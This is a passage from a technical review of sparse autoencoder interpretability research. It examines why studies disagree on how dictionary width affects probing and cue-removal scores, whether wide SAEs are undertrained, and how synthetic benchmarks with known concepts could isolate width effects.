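Karvonen and colleagues also found different effects of width within their own results. Width hardly changed their probing scores but clearly affected several other scores that depend on finding the right latents.

A cue-removal test shows why published width comparisons can disagree. Researchers train a probe on biographies in which, for example, every professor is male and every nurse is female. They then set a small number of gender-related latents to zero, usually 20, and measure how much better the probe distinguishes professors from nurses on balanced data. If gender has split into 60 latents, removing it requires zeroing nearly all of them, so zeroing 20 leaves most of it in place. But a one-latent probe for gender may still do well if one of the 60 fires often enough.

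Feature splitting should make removal scores fall at smaller dictionary widths than detection scores do, and this happened for most designs. Leask and colleagues saw a similar trend in GPT-2, where scores on a different removal test generally got worse as dictionaries widened, though not with every increase in width.

Larger dictionaries may score worse on the removal tests simply because 20 latents are a smaller share of them. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by removing between 5 and 500 latents. They report that designs without nested dictionaries still tended to do worse at the larger width, although the ReLU SAEs, which have the lowest scores on this test, improved. Chanin found that both removal tests are unreliable, which weakens this evidence. The absorption scores don't have that problem and show the same decline.

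A removal test is a better guide to how hard it would be to delete a spurious cue from an SAE-based safety detector than to how well the detector will work. If the score falls as SAE width increases, that isn't evidence that the detector will get worse.

### Undertrained wide dictionaries

A wide dictionary has more directions to learn, so training every width on the same amount of text could make the wide ones look worse than they are. Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens an SAE needs before its reconstruction stops improving. That number grows with dictionary width $p$, roughly as $p^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 Small and $p^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. The table uses the GPT-2 Small exponent for the other SAE collections.

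| SAEs | Increase in width | Increase in tokens needed | Increase in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | 128 times | 18 times | None |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 16 times | 5.3 times | None |
| Gemma Scope | 64 times | 12 times | 4 times |
| *Shaped SAEs* | 2 times | 1.5 times | None |

In all four collections, the widest SAEs received less training relative to what their size required than the narrowest ones did. If this affected probing, it would favour narrow dictionaries. It would also help explain why Gao and colleagues found a better trend with width, if their wide SAEs were trained enough. They report that probe losses on their GPT-4 SAEs improved throughout training, so training on more text can improve latents for probing.

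The absolute number of training tokens makes undertraining a less likely explanation for Karvonen and colleagues' results. They tested some of their 16,000-latent SAEs during training and found that many scores were close to their final values after 50 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE four times as wide would need about 115 million tokens to reach the same stage, and they used 500 million. For Leask and colleagues' widest SAE, the rule gives about 150 million tokens, half of what they used. Both estimates are rough because the rule describes reconstruction and comes from a different set of SAEs.

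Matryoshka SAEs provide a stronger test of whether a shortage of training text explains why wider dictionaries do worse. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on the same 500 million tokens as the other designs. The Matryoshka SAEs generally improved with width on the cue-removal test, while most of the others got worse. A shortage of text should have held back all the designs. Splitting and absorption would explain the difference, because the Matryoshka loss discourages both.

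The SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* may well be undertrained. They were trained on only about 29 million tokens at either width, less than the 50 million at which the 16,000-latent SAEs in SAEBench had nearly levelled off. At layer 12 with an L0 of 40, only 62% of the latents in the paper's 16,384-wide dictionary for ordinary activations fired during evaluation, so doubling its width might add few working latents. Even a direct comparison of the paper's two widths would be weak evidence of how width affects fully trained SAEs.

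### A cleaner check with known concepts

Artificial data could settle several of these questions, because the researcher knows which concepts are present in every example. *SynthSAEBench* provides 768-dimensional activations built from 16,384 known concepts, with hierarchies and correlations like those that cause absorption and hedging. But its main experiments keep the SAE width at 4,096, so they don't test the effect of width. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used artificial data, but they increased dictionary size along with the number of concepts, so their results don't isolate the effect of width.

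*SynthSAEBench* keeps width fixed, so it can test the effect of L0 separately. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, single latents detected more instances of their concepts but also fired more often when the concept was absent. Two dictionaries with the same width and underlying concepts can therefore differ as detectors if their L0 values differ. Scores barely varied across five training seeds for most designs, so these trends are much clearer than those on language-model benchmarks.

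The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88 when each latent served as a detector for its closest concept. Dense probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common concepts averaged 0.974. Both figures come from data in which every concept is a direction, so a gap can arise without the more complicated representations of a language model. The comparison doesn't show whether more latents would close the gap.

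A width sweep on this data would take little compute, since an SAE with 4,096 latents trains in 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. Widths from 1,024 to 65,536 would include dictionaries with far fewer latents than concepts and others with far more. Hedging should cause most of the harm to probes in narrow dictionaries, while splitting and absorption should cause most of it in wide ones. If one-latent probes, probes on selected latents and ridge probes on the whole dictionary did best at different widths, the choice of probe could by itself explain much of the published disagreement.
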